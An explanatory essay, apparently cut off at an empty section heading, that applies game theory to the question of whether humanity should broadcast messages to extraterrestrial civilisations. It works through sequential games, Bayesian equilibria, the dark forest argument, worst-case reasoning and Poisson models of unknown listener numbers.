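# Should Humanity Message Extraterrestrial Civilisations? The Game-Theoretic Case for Silence

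## The choice to broadcast and the kind of game it creates

Messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) is the practice of deliberately sending signals into space for other civilisations to notice. In the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), by contrast, astronomers mainly listen for radio signals. Since the 1970s a small number of scientists, artists and companies have aimed messages at about thirty stars, and other scientists have objected from the beginning. Some opponents use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, to argue that a civilisation does best to stay silent if it does not know how many others exist, how strong they are or what they want. Both sides have formal models, and the results depend largely on how the modeller sets up the game.

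### Listening and sending

Modern SETI dates to 1959, when the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison calculated that human transmitters were becoming just strong enough, and receivers just sensitive enough, to communicate between stars. The American astronomer Frank Drake searched for such signals the next year. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (Wright, Haramia and Swiney, 2022) describes how the field has since widened to include traces not meant as messages, such as industrial waste heat. None of these searches has found a confirmed signal. This result is usually called the Great Silence, a name that *Dark Forest* (PBS Wisconsin, 2024), an episode of the physics programme *PBS Space Time*, credits to the author David Brin. Explanations range from the absence of other civilisations to the dark forest hypothesis, which holds that civilisations are numerous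 but hide because others destroy those that reveal themselves.

Early researchers did not separate listening from sending. Williams (2026), in *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part I*, notes that Drake led the first SETI experiment and also had a large part in the first true message. The Russian radio scientist Alexander Zaitsev, who had sent several messages himself, coined the name METI only in 2006. SETI researchers had a standard list of seven unknowns, including where to search, when, and at what wavelength. In *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, Zaitsev restated each one for the sender and added two more, which were why we should transmit at all and whether doing so is dangerous.

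Histories of messages to the stars usually start on 16 November 1974, although Soviet engineers had bounced a few words of Morse code off Venus in 1962. In the 1974 broadcast, Drake and his colleagues at the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent a 1,679-bit picture towards M13, a globular cluster (a dense ball of several hundred thousand stars) about 24,000 light years away. *The Last Arecibo Message* (2024) calls it the most powerful broadcast anyone had yet aimed into deep space. It lasted three minutes, which Wright and colleagues think was probably too brief for anyone to have a realistic chance of catching it. Its makers meant it mainly to demonstrate what radio astronomy could do. Even so, Martin Ryle, a radio astronomer and Nobel laureate, publicly proposed a ban on further attempts.

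Later senders chose nearer targets. In 1983 two Japanese astronomers used a dish at Stanford to send thirteen pictures to the star Altair for the anniversary of a manga magazine. According to *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part IV* (Williams, 2026), the last picture includes a toast and the chemical formula of alcohol. Zaitsev sent his own messages from a 70-metre radar dish at Evpatoria in Crimea. The two Cosmic Calls of 1999 and 2003 carried a kind of illustrated encyclopaedia, and the Teen Age Message of 2001 included theremin music. The table uses distances from Zaitsev and Williams, and its last column doubles the travel time.

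| Message | Sent | Target | Distance (light years) | Arrival | Earliest reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arecibo message | 1974 | M13 cluster | about 24,000 | about 25,974 | about 50,000 |
| Message to Altair | 1983 | Altair | 16.7 | 2000 | 2017 |
| Cosmic Call 1 | 1999 | four Sun-like stars | 51.8 to 70.5 | 2051 to 2069 | 2103 |
| Teen Age Message | 2001 | six Sun-like stars | 45.9 to 68.5 | 2047 to 2070 | 2093 |
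| Cosmic Call 2 | 2003 | five stars | 32.8 to 45.9 | 2036 to 2049 | 2069 |

Only the Altair message has had time to get a reply, and none has come. A message can also arrive without being detected. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011) used Cosmic Call 1 as a test case and concluded that such signals are faint and that even very near neighbours would be very unlikely to detect them. The game that follows therefore concerns a broadcast strong enough for someone to detect, which Earth may not yet have made.

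### Earth and a listener 50 light years away

Suppose Earth is considering sending a powerful message to a star 50 light years away. Zaitsev's team did something similar in 2001 and 2003, when it sent messages toward 47 Ursae Majoris, about 46 light years away. The players are Earth and whoever may live near that star. As a starting simplification, each planet counts as one player, although in practice anyone with a large enough dish can act alone.

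Earth moves first and can either broadcast or stay silent and listen. A listener that picks up the broadcast can then ignore it, reply, or strike, meaning attack a planet that has not attacked it. Game theorists call this a sequential game because the players move in turn and a later player may see what an earlier one did. Each path through the game ends in a payoff for each player, a number for how much that player values the outcome. In this example, Earth's payoff is 0 if it stays silent or nobody responds, 1 if it gets a friendly reply, and −1,000 if the listener destroys it. These numbers are invented and mean only that destruction would be a thousand times as bad for Earth as a friendly reply would be good.

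The choice to broadcast would be easy if humanity knew who was listening. But there are four unknowns, and each affects the choice differently: whether anyone is there; how many civilisations there are, near the target or off to the side where part of the beam may spill; how powerful they are, and so whether they could strike across 50 light years; and what they want.

Astronomers have made some headway on existence and number. Drake wrote an equation for the number of civilisations in the galaxy whose signals humans might pick up, which Williams (2026), in *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part III*, sets out:

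N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

Here R\* is the rate at which stars form, f_p the share of stars with planets, and n_e the number of habitable planets around each such star. The next three factors are the shares of those planets on which life appears, then intelligence, then transmitters, and L is how long a civilisation keeps transmitting. Recent estimates put R\* between 2 and 16 stars a year, and astronomers have found more than 6,000 planets around other stars, according to a review by Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*. Nobody has measured the last four factors. Better telescopes could in principle help with all of these factors, but it is hard to see how they could reveal a civilisation's motives. Even a confirmed signal would show only that another civilisation exists, not what it wants.

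The standard way to reason under this kind of ignorance comes from the Hungarian-American economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1967 and 1968. Before him, theorists faced an endless regress in which Earth has to guess what the listener wants, the listener has to guess what Earth guesses, and so on. Harsanyi added an extra player, chance, which moves first and draws a type for each real player. A type is the set of private facts that determines what a player can do and what it wants. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the odds of the draw. This turns a game of incomplete information, where players do not know what game they are in, into a known game with an unseen first move, which is easier to analyse. An empty star system can be included as a type that never does anything.

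In the example, suppose chance draws a listener that will reply with probability 0.1 and one that will strike with probability 0.001, and that otherwise nobody responds. Broadcasting is then worth 0.1 × 1 − 0.001 × 1,000 = −0.9 to Earth, and silence is worth 0, so Earth should keep quiet. If the striking type is a hundred times rarer, at one in 100,000, broadcasting is worth 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09, and Earth should send. Only the odds differ between the two cases, and Harsanyi's method takes those odds as an input. An insurer can estimate its odds from past claims, but Earth has no comparable record because it knows of only one civilisation, its own.

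### Three meanings of "best"

Arguments about METI often call a strategy best without saying in which sense, and game theory has several.

A dominant strategy is one that is best whatever the other players do. Silence is not dominant in the example, because broadcasting earns 1 and silence earns nothing against a listener that is sure to reply. At most, silence is the better choice given the odds. PBS Wisconsin calls destruction the dominant strategy for a civilisation that has noticed another and can ignore it, reply to it or destroy it. Its argument is that ignoring and replying both leave open a future attack, which would be an infinite loss, while destroying the other side brings only a finite one. But destruction isn't dominant by the textbook definition. If the other side would never attack, ignoring it loses nothing, while a strike uses up resources, unless plunder makes up for them.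 The programme's conclusion comes from the infinite loss. Any chance of an infinite loss above zero outweighs everything finite, so it doesn't matter whether that chance is one in ten or one in a trillion, even though the game is supposed to be about not knowing the odds.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A game may have several. *Dark Forest Theory*, an online derivation with computer-checked proofs, finds that for a range of odds, two civilisations that have located each other can settle into either an equilibrium where both strike or one where both hold back. Anyone who says that "the" Nash equilibrium is to attack is therefore assuming something about the odds or about how the players choose between equilibria.

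A Nash equilibrium can also rest on a threat that the player making it would not want to carry out, and this weakness in the concept matters for silence. Suppose the listener plans to strike anyone it hears, although striking would always leave it worse off, and Earth stays silent. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. Earth would provoke a strike by speaking, and the listener never has to carry out its plan while Earth is silent.

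Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules such cases out. It requires each move to be the player's best, given what the player believes at that point. It also requires players to revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, wherever the rule applies. The listener knows as little about Earth as Earth knows about the listener, so suppose it starts with a 25% belief that an unknown civilisation is aggressive. Suppose also that aggressive civilisations broadcast one time in five and peaceful ones three times in five. When a broadcast arrives, the chance that its sender is aggressive is (0.25 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6), or 10%, so Earth looks safer to the listener for having broadcast. If both kinds broadcast equally often, the listener's belief would stay at 25%.

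If no civilisation of any type ever broadcasts, a broadcast has probability zero, and Bayes's rule doesn't apply because the listener would have to divide zero by zero. The modeller then has to choose what the listener would believe. If the listener would take any broadcaster for a threat and strike, everyone stays silent and the equilibrium holds. If it would take a broadcaster for a harmless novice and reply, some civilisation has reason to broadcast, and silence is no longer an equilibrium. A silent galaxy can therefore be a valid equilibrium that depends on a belief nobody has ever had occasion to test.

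### What a century of delay does

Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so a reply from a star x light years away takes at least 2x years. If Earth broadcasts in 2030 to a star 50 light years away, the message arrives in 2080 and a reply reaches Earth in 2130 at the earliest. A projectile launched from there in 2080 at half the speed of light would arrive in 2180. Everyone who took part in the decision to send would be dead before the reply or the projectile arrived.

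Earth therefore moves without seeing any response, and it cannot take the move back because nothing travels faster than light. If Earth broadcasts in 2030 and changes its mind in 2031, its retraction reaches the star in 2081, a year after the message, and amounts to a second broadcast. Earth could instead stay silent in 2030 and still broadcast in 2031, after another year of listening. This asymmetry favours waiting to some extent, even for a civilisation that rates the danger low, but only as long as it learns something by waiting.

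The delay also makes information stale. The listener in 2080 learns about the Earth of 2030, and whatever it sends back reaches the Earth of 2130 or later. Neither side can judge the other's present strength from its past signals, because technology may have changed greatly in the meantime. According to PBS Wisconsin, a century of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles about every two years, would multiply that power a quadrillion times. The problem remains even if the trend doesn't last that long.

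According to the same programme, the encounter can be treated as a sequential game because distance prevents either side from reacting to the other in real time, but this is only partly right. In game theory, whether moves are sequential depends on what each player has seen before acting, not on when they act. If the listener sent its own message in 2000, that message is still on its way when Earth broadcasts in 2030, so neither side has seen the other's message before sending its own. For the purposes of this game, any two broadcasts less than 50 years apart are simultaneous.

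Finally, delay weakens repeated interaction, the usual route to cooperation between parties who do not trust each other. Players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish a breach in later rounds, but the threat is weaker when rounds are a century apart. *Dark Forest Theory* puts the weight of the next round at roughly e^(−rτ), where r is the rate at which a civilisation discounts the future and τ is the round-trip time. For τ = 100 years, the weight is 0.37 at a discount rate of 1% a year and 0.90 at 0.1%, so a very patient civilisation largely escapes the problem. *Broadcasting in the Dark Forest* (2016), an early attempt at a formal model, treats the limit on the speed of communication and travel as a further assumption that the dark forest argument needs, because cooperative equilibria could survive if contact were quick and easy.

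### Where the label comes from

Writers often call this a "sequential and incomplete information game" and tend to draw a conclusion about strategy from it. Vidal and colleagues write that, according to game theory, an advanced civilisation's best strategy in such games is to remain undetected. They cite a 2020 online essay by Shehab Yasser and an economics paper, Fudenberg and Tirole's *Sequential Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (1983). Popular accounts of the dark forest hypothesis also rely on the economics paper.

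Fudenberg and Tirole analyse haggling as a game. A seller names a price to a buyer whose valuation the seller does not know. If the buyer refuses, the seller may name a second and final price. Each move reveals information. A refusal suggests that the buyer does not value the goods very highly, which gives the seller reason to lower the price. A keen buyer may therefore refuse the first offer to get a better one. They solve for the game's perfect Bayesian equilibrium and ask how the cost of delay, the range of prices both sides would accept and the length of the bargaining affect the chance of impasse and of concessions. One surprising result is that a bargainer can do better when delay costs it more.

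The bargaining game has no bearing on whether to hide from aliens. The buyer and seller each know that the other exists, both stand to gain from a deal, and at worst they fail to reach one. Neither can destroy the other or stay undiscovered. The game shares only its form with Earth's choice, as do many other situations, including poker and job interviews. That form doesn't determine whether Earth should broadcast, because the two sets of odds worked out above for Earth and its listener both give sequential games of incomplete information, one with silence as the answer and one with broadcasting.

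The conclusion that humanity should stay silent must rest on premises about the payoffs, the odds and the available moves. Vidal and colleagues state one such premise when they discuss the case for attacking whoever transmits: the possible loss from annihilation must outweigh any benefit from curiosity or collaboration. *Dark Forest Theory* sets out its premises more thoroughly. It starts with two axioms from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, that survival is a civilisation's first need and that civilisations keep growing while matter stays finite. It then shows that these are not enough, because two civilisations can satisfy both axioms and live in peace if, for example, each can verify the other's intentions or defence is much easier than attack. The paper therefore adds five conditions: no authority stands above the players, intentions are unverifiable, signals are slow, technology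 can leap ahead without warning, and striking first brings an advantage.

Under the condition on intentions, no signal changes the receiver's estimate of the sender's type, since friendly and hostile civilisations can send identical signals. This fits poorly with the cited game by Fudenberg and Tirole, where the analysis depends on moves carrying information about the player who makes them. They also caution that common beliefs about how such games respond to a change in costs or timing "should be checked in the particular game being discussed".

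## The argument for silence, premise by premise

The argument for silence has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some civilisation that could hear Earth may be hostile and able to destroy it.
2. A broadcast raises the chance that this civilisation finds Earth.
3. Earth cannot tell hostile listeners from friendly ones before it sends.
4. Destruction would outweigh anything humanity could gain from contact.

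Therefore, Earth does best to stay silent.

Premise 1 is hard to deny as worded, because it claims only that such a civilisation may exist. Such a civilisation is also likely to be strong. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, point out that humans have had radio for only about a century. Any civilisation we meet has probably had its technology for far longer, and humanity would almost certainly lose a fight with it. Premise 2 concerns exposure, which is how much a given transmission raises the chance of Earth being detected. Exposure is zero for a listener that already knows about Earth. Premise 3 rules out the easy solution of messaging only the friendly civilisations.

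All four premises appear in the technosignature review by Vidal and colleagues, though not as a list. They write that transmitting would reveal Earth's location, that nobody knows what a listener would want, and that in the worst case a malevolent civilisation would destroy life on Earth, perhaps with "deadly probes". They call remaining undetected the best strategy and name two alternatives: signalling, which could bring either an attack or a friendly exchange, and staying silent while listening. It's odd to call listening an alternative to hiding, since a radio receiver doesn't reveal its user's location and a civilisation can do both at once.

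Premise 4 is the only one they explicitly call an assumption. They count curiosity and collaboration among the benefits of contact, but not survival, although contact might conceivably save humanity from a disaster of its own making.

### Solving the game backwards

Game theorists usually solve a sequential game by backward induction, starting from the last move and working towards the first. In Earth's game, chance first draws the listener, then Earth broadcasts or stays silent, and finally a listener that has detected Earth responds. Chance can draw nobody, an indifferent civilisation, a friendly one, or a hostile one that is able to strike. Premise 3 applies at Earth's move, because Earth cannot tell the four possibilities apart and has to make one choice for all of them.

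At the last level, a hostile listener strikes, a friendly one replies, an indifferent one ignores the message, and an empty system does nothing. The game defines the types by these responses, so it does not show whether any real civilisation would find an attack worthwhile. One level up, Earth averages over the possible listeners. It does this for silence as well as for broadcasting, because someone might find a silent Earth anyway, for instance through its radio leakage. The choice therefore depends on how much a broadcast changes the expected outcome.

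Let h be the chance that the listener is hostile and able to strike, f the chance that it is friendly, L the loss from destruction, G the gain from a friendly reply, and e the exposure. Broadcasting changes Earth's expected payoff by

e × (f × G − h × L)

Silence is better when the expected loss from hostile listeners (h × L) is larger than the expected gain from friendly ones (f × G), which means h/f is larger than G/L. If a friendly reply has a value of 1 and destruction has a value of −1,000, silence is better whenever hostile listeners are more than a thousandth as likely as friendly ones.

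Exposure, the chance that a broadcast alerts a listener, multiplies both the expected benefit and the expected harm, so it determines how much is at stake but not whether broadcasting is better than silence. This holds only if a broadcast is equally likely to alert friendly and hostile listeners, which may not be true. Baum and colleagues mention civilisations that have detected Earth's radio leakage but do not plan to answer until they receive a deliberate message. A broadcast could change a great deal if such a civilisation were friendly, but a hostile one that had detected the leakage would not need the message to find us.

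The formula also shows a gap in the argument. Whether silence is the better choice depends on the ratio of h to f, and neither number appears in the premises. The claim that a listener "may be hostile" is true whether the chance is one in ten or one in ten trillion. The conclusion follows only if someone supplies the odds or reads premise 4 so strongly that the odds no longer matter.

### A game in which hiding always wins

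*Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) turns episodes from Liu Cixin's novels into formal games. One of these, the survival game, is about whether to hide, and it can be analysed without estimating probabilities. Its players are Earth and Trisolaris, the alien civilisation in the novels. Each knows that the other exists and that there may be more civilisations it has never detected.

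*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) compares sixteen treatments of whether to strike a neighbour, including this one, and quotes the latter's main result that hiding is "a strictly dominant strategy". Hiding dominates because a civilisation that reveals its position "invites destruction", either by the other player or by an unknown civilisation. The simplest numbers that fit this description are 1 for survival and 0 for destruction, which make Earth's payoffs as follows:

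| | Trisolaris hides | Trisolaris reveals itself |
|---|---|---|
| Earth hides | 1 | 1 |
| Earth reveals itself | 0 | 0 |

Hiding is the dominant strategy because of the bottom-right entry, where both civilisations reveal themselves. If Trisolaris hides, Earth has little to gain by revealing itself, since nobody will answer. But if both reveal themselves, they could trade or share knowledge, and Earth might prefer that to hiding. The survival game rules this out because someone always destroys a civilisation that has revealed itself.

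Suppose instead that destruction follows with probability p, and that contact adds g to the payoff of a civilisation that survives. The bottom-right entry becomes (1 − p) × (1 + g). If p is 1, the entry is 0 however valuable contact would be. If p is 0.1 and g is 0.5, the entry is 1.35, more than the 1 that Earth gets by hiding. Earth then does best to reveal itself if Trisolaris does, but to hide if Trisolaris hides, because revealing itself would bring no contact and leave it with 0.9. Universal hiding remains an equilibrium, but mutual contact is now one too, and neither strategy is dominant. With g at 0.5, hiding is dominant only when p is above one third.

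So the dominance comes from treating destruction as certain, or at least very likely. Navarro and Pereau make a similar choice in a separate game about first contact. According to Dam, a revealed Earth in that game "faces the risk" of attack by a third civilisation, and they give this risk a payoff of 0.

The survival game also lets unknown civilisations do only one thing, which is destroy. In Dam's own model, an unobserved civilisation can help as well as attack, and either possibility can reverse the decision a player would make by considering only the neighbour it knows. That model is about whether to strike a known neighbour, so it can't settle whether to broadcast. The objection to the table is still fair, because if Earth knows nothing about a third party, it has no more reason to assume that party would attack than that it would help.

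### Planning for the worst case

Someone who accepts that silence is not dominant may still refuse to gamble on unknown odds. Such a player can use the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In Earth's game, the worst result of broadcasting is −1,000 and the worst result of silence appears to be 0, so Earth stays silent. This reading fits the premises well because maximin requires only that a hostile listener be possible.

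Maximin has two weaknesses. First, it would rule out a broadcast that carried a one-in-a-trillion chance of attack and was otherwise certain to bring a cure for every disease, which few people would accept. Second, it works only if silence is safe. A hostile civilisation could find a silent Earth by its leakage, and Baum and colleagues note that the earliest radio transmissions have already travelled about 100 light years. If destruction is possible either way, both options have a worst outcome of −1,000 and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

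The usual alternative is expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. A large but finite loss then makes a strong but conditional case for silence. If destruction is a million times as bad as a friendly reply is good, Earth should stay silent unless friendly listeners outnumber hostile ones by more than a million to one. A supporter of METI would have to defend that extraordinary ratio or argue that the gain is much larger than an exchange of greetings, which would lower the required ratio.

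Dam uses a compromise between these two rules, which decision theorists call contamination. A player starts from its best estimate of the odds but keeps back some weight, w, for the possibility that the estimate is wrong in the most damaging way. Applied to Earth's choice, this gives a striking result. Take the favourable odds from the earlier example, a one-in-ten chance of a friendly reply and a one-in-100,000 chance of a strike, which made broadcasting worth 0.09. The most damaging error would be that a strike is certain, so broadcasting is now worth

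(1 − w) × 0.09 − w × 1,000

This turns negative once w passes about 0.00009. Earth would have to be more than 99.99% confident in its odds before sending.

Under the unfavourable odds, where a strike is a hundred times likelier, silence was ahead by 0.9. The most damaging error for a silent Earth would be passing up a certain friendly reply worth 1, and silence stays ahead until w reaches 47%. So at these payoffs, Earth needs to know far more to justify broadcasting than to justify silence. This is a better argument for caution than maximin because it takes evidence into account and still holds if silence carries some risk.

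The argument for silence assumes that Earth loses at most one friendly reply by staying silent. If contact might save humanity from destruction, the missed opportunity could be worth 1,000 instead of 1. Silence would then be the better choice only while w was below about 0.09%, and its advantage over broadcasting would be much smaller.

### Why an infinite loss proves too much

Another way to avoid estimating the odds is to treat extinction as an infinite loss, as the PBS Wisconsin programme does, so that any chance of it outweighs every finite gain. This has some appeal because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and many people feel that no benefit could compensate for that loss.

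But the same reasoning rules out every act that carries any chance of ruin. It rules out listening, because a malicious message might carry something like a computer virus. It also rules out planetary radar, which astronomers use to track asteroids, because the radar sends powerful beams into space. Switching the radar off is ruled out too, because somebody might then miss an asteroid. Every option has an expected payoff of minus infinity, however unlikely the ruin, because a trillionth of infinity is still infinity. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer silence.

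Silence itself fails this test. Baum and colleagues discuss the possibility that a benevolent civilisation would put advice on avoiding technological catastrophe in its first message. This may be very unlikely, but it is possible, so humanity could die out because it never made contact. If any chance of extinction is intolerable, so is this one. The same problem arises in Pascal's wager, where the promise of infinite reward loses its force as a reason to believe in God if a rival god might punish that belief.

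There is a more sensible way to put survival first. Earth could try to make its total chance of extinction as small as possible and consider other benefits only to break ties. This avoids the infinities, but it brings back the odds. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of destroying itself at some point after a reply could arrive, that the chance of a friendly reply is one in ten, and that advice from the stars would prevent one such disaster in a hundred. Broadcasting would then lower the risk of self-destruction by

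0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one chance in 10,000. If the chance of a hostile strike is one in 1,000, silence is safer. If it is one in 100,000, broadcasting is. These numbers are as invented as the earlier ones, and the help could come too late, since an exchange over 50 light years takes at least a century. But even someone who cares about nothing except survival would need to compare the two probabilities.

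### What contact could bring

Premise 4 reduces the possible outcomes of contact to two, destruction and some lesser gain. Baum and colleagues thought that most writers on contact had considered only one or two outcomes, usually those the writers hoped for or feared. They therefore collected scenarios from fifty years of scientific literature and from fiction, and divided them into beneficial, neutral and harmful. The table covers the beneficial and harmful scenarios and separates them by whether a signal alone could cause them, which matters for METI.

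| | A signal is enough | Something physical has to reach Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | proof that others exist; discussion of mathematics and science; advice on avoiding catastrophe; help with hunger, poverty or disease | technology captured from a failed attack; rescue by another civilisation |
| Harms | a computer virus; hazardous biological information; demoralising cultural influence; human conflict over how to respond | attack, enslavement or being eaten; destruction to make better use of Earth's resources or to protect others from humanity; disease, invasive species and accidents; runaway machines or physics experiments |

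Some of the gains are smaller than they sound. Detection alone would settle whether humans are alone, but Baum and colleagues compare it to the Copernican revolution, which changed how people thought without radically altering geopolitics. They expect a conversation about physics or chemistry could teach humans more, since the same principles probably hold everywhere. They are less confident that alien knowledge would help with social problems on Earth. The neutral scenarios temper both hope and fear. For example, a decoded signal might turn out to be the equivalent of old television programmes, and the public might quickly lose interest.

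Some of the harmful scenarios involve no malice. Visitors could bring a disease that does not infect humans but ruins their crops, or they could accidentally crush people during an unrelated manoeuvre. A civilisation that valued all lives equally might even destroy humanity deliberately because it believed that other uses of Earth's resources could support more lives. Goodwill towards living things in general therefore does not guarantee humanity's safety, which makes premise 3 stronger than it first appears. Even if a listener sincerely described its ethics, humanity might not be able to predict how it would act.

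Baum and colleagues list many harmful outcomes, but they give no probabilities and note that the length of the list is not evidence that harm is likely. The list can still improve the terms in the calculation.

Most of the gains need only a signal, while the worst harms generally need something physical to cross interstellar space. A civilisation could therefore be able to help Earth without being able to attack it, which somewhat favours broadcasting. But several of the gains don't require a broadcast, because astronomers could discover another civilisation, and perhaps receive its advice, by listening. Only the gains that Earth would miss without broadcasting should count towards G, so G is smaller than the total value of contact unless other civilisations are waiting for Earth to transmit first.

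### Asking for help

*Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Borisenko, 2026) proposes that astronomers look for benevolent civilisations that want to communicate, rather than for every conceivable kind. Such civilisations could help humanity survive the risks it creates for itself, and finding them might also discourage humans from adopting the dark forest view and attacking another civilisation.

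Borisenko argues that a civilisation that settles other stars soon loses control of its colonies, which could then turn on it, so it has to learn to cooperate with them. Cooperating civilisations can defend one another against aggressors and therefore outlast them. Over a billion years, they spread until they occupy between 1% and 99% of habitable planets, then stop because further expansion no longer benefits them. Borisenko concludes that there is almost certainly a friendly civilisation within 100 light years, among about 1,000 candidate stars.

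That neighbour would announce itself with a 1,030-nanometre infrared laser, perhaps for about a day once a decade. Such rare signals would explain why nobody on Earth has noticed. The neighbour would then send a message with instructions for replying, and possibly statistics on how young civilisations tend to fail.

Borisenko also answers Stephen Hawking, the physicist who warned that contact could go as badly for humanity as colonisation did for many peoples on Earth. Borisenko argues that Hawking was projecting human politics onto civilisations in a very different position. Human aggression, on this account, grew out of competition for scarce resources, but civilisations at different stars have no resources within easy reach of both, and carrying material between stars would not be worth the effort. This is a reasonable argument against plunder as a motive, but it does not address a civilisation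 that attacks out of fear or to protect others from humanity.

The claim that we almost certainly have a neighbour is the weakest part of the proposal. It assumes that at least one civilisation began spreading through the galaxy long ago, and nobody knows whether any did. Even if one did, the low end of Borisenko's own range doesn't make a neighbour nearly certain. If one in ten of the 1,000 candidate stars has a habitable planet and 1% of those planets are occupied, there would be an average of one occupied planet within range and a 37% chance of none.

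The claim that aggressors must be rare is also less secure than it looks. Borisenko relies on Korhonen's *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) for the advantages of collective defence, but Korhonen's argument concerns deterrence: an attacker cannot be sure that no undetected civilisation will retaliate. That uncertainty might well make attacks less common, but it doesn't establish that a defensive network exists. And Borisenko's network would build weapons only after an aggressor had revealed itself, which would be too late for the first victim.

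In Borisenko's argument, cooperation has an evolutionary advantage only because hostile civilisations keep emerging. One example is a young civilisation, convinced of the dark forest hypothesis, that detects a neighbour's beacon and attacks the neighbour. This concedes the first two premises of the argument for silence. Borisenko could reply that hostile civilisations are very rare, but if a friendly reply is worth 1 and destruction is worth −1,000, there would have to be fewer than one for every thousand friendly civilisations for messaging to be worthwhile.

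Borisenko admits that nobody can physically verify data received from another star, and infers that members of the network must keep to strict honesty. That reason for honesty applies only to members. A hostile outsider could copy the laser, the greeting and the offer of help, so a search designed for benevolent civilisations can't by itself exclude those that imitate them.

Despite these problems, the proposal's first step, watching 1,000 stars for a laser flash, would not expose Earth. It would also test the theory, because several decades of continuous observation without a flash would be strong evidence against a beacon that repeats about every ten years. If a flash did come, any advice in the message that followed would arrive without a round-trip delay. Earth would expose itself only if it replied, and by then it would have at least one signal to study. An opponent of METI could accept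 all four premises of the argument for silence and still support this search.

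## Not knowing how many civilisations there are or how strong

The game so far has had at most one listener. But a radio beam widens as it travels and continues past its target to any stars behind it. Any civilisation in its path with a good enough receiver could pick up the message, and the sender doesn't know how many such civilisations there are.

### One enemy is enough

Let λ be the average number of civilisations that would hear a given broadcast. Suppose the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, which statisticians use for counts of rare, independent events such as accidents at a road junction. The chance that nobody hears the broadcast is then e^(−λ), or 37% when λ is 1.

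Suppose also that a share f of listeners are friendly, a share h are hostile and able to strike, and the rest do nothing. The numbers of friendly and hostile listeners are then independent and Poisson, with means λf and λh. The probability that at least one friendly listener hears the message is 1 − e^(−λf), and the probability that at least one hostile listener does is 1 − e^(−λh).

If Earth gains G when any friend hears and loses L when any enemy does, broadcasting changes its expected payoff by

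G × (1 − e^(−λf)) − L × (1 − e^(−λh))

Broadcasting is therefore worthwhile when

L/G < (1 − e^(−λf)) / (1 − e^(−λh))

The right-hand side is a break-even ratio, the largest loss at which Earth should still send a message, expressed as a multiple of the value of a friendly reply. The table assumes that half of all listeners are friendly and one in a hundred is hostile and capable.

| Average number of listeners (λ) | Chance a friend hears | Chance an enemy hears | Break-even L/G |
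|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.01% | 49.9 |
| 1 | 39.3% | 1.0% | 39.5 |
| 10 | 99.3% | 9.5% | 10.4 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63.2% | 1.6 |

When there are few listeners, the chances of a friendly reply and of a strike are both roughly proportional to λ, so λ cancels and the break-even ratio is f/h, or 50, the same as for a single listener. With more listeners, Earth soon becomes almost sure of one friend, and further friends add nothing. But the chance of an enemy keeps rising, and one enemy is enough to destroy Earth. Between 10 and 100 listeners, the chance of a friendly reply barely changes while the chance of a strike rises more than sixfold.

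If destruction is a thousand times as bad as a friendly reply is good, silence is better in every row. But suppose only one listener in 10,000 is both hostile and able to destroy us. The break-even ratio is then 5,000 with one listener and drops below 1,000 at about ten. So if destruction is a thousand times as bad, Earth should broadcast when there are fewer than about ten listeners and stay silent when there are more, even though each listener is equally likely to be friendly in both cases.

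This result depends on how the formula counts gains. The formula includes no gain from a second friend. If each friend instead had different science to share, worth G, the expected gain from 100 listeners would be 50G and the break-even ratio would be 79 instead of 1.6. More listeners would then strengthen the case for broadcasting. But the formula also counts the gain from a friendly reply even if an enemy destroys Earth. If destruction cancelled that gain, the ratio at 100 listeners would be only 0.6.

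The listeners' dispositions may also be correlated. If they all descend from one civilisation that settled the region and still share its outlook, they are either all friendly or all hostile, and the break-even ratio stays at 50 however many there are. The value of h may also depend on λ. If hostile civilisations destroy whoever they hear, a region with a hundred surviving civilisations probably has few hostile ones, unless everyone there is hiding.

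### Games with an unknown number of players

In Harsanyi's method, chance determines each player's type, but the number of players is known. Myerson (1994), in *Population Uncertainty and Poisson Games*, defined games in which the players do not know who else is playing. He showed that, under two simplifying conditions, the numbers of players of each type are independent Poisson variables, as in the calculation above. Milchtaich later generalised the idea to games in which chance determines both the number and the types of players, with Harsanyi's games as a special case.

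One of Myerson's conditions, environmental equivalence, is that a player has the same beliefs about the other players as an outside observer has about the whole game. Humanity would then learn nothing from its own existence about how many other civilisations there are. That is reasonable if λ is known. But some philosophers argue that, when λ is unknown, finding oneself alive is evidence for a universe with many observers, which would raise Earth's estimate of λ. Others reject this reasoning.

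A larger group can favour risk over caution in such games. *Group size as selection device* (De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni, 2026) studies a choice between a safe action and a risky one that pays off only if enough others take it too. Its example is a new online platform for practising a foreign language. A few enthusiasts always subscribe, a few sceptics never do, and everyone else would like to join if at least one other person does. When people have slightly imprecise information about the expected number of participants, this last group all stay away if that number is below about two and all join if it is above.

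The crowd encourages people there because extra participants can only help, whereas in Earth's game any extra listener might be the one that strikes. The subscribers also have a good idea of how large the crowd is, but astronomers have no comparable estimate of how many civilisations there are.

### How many listeners there might be

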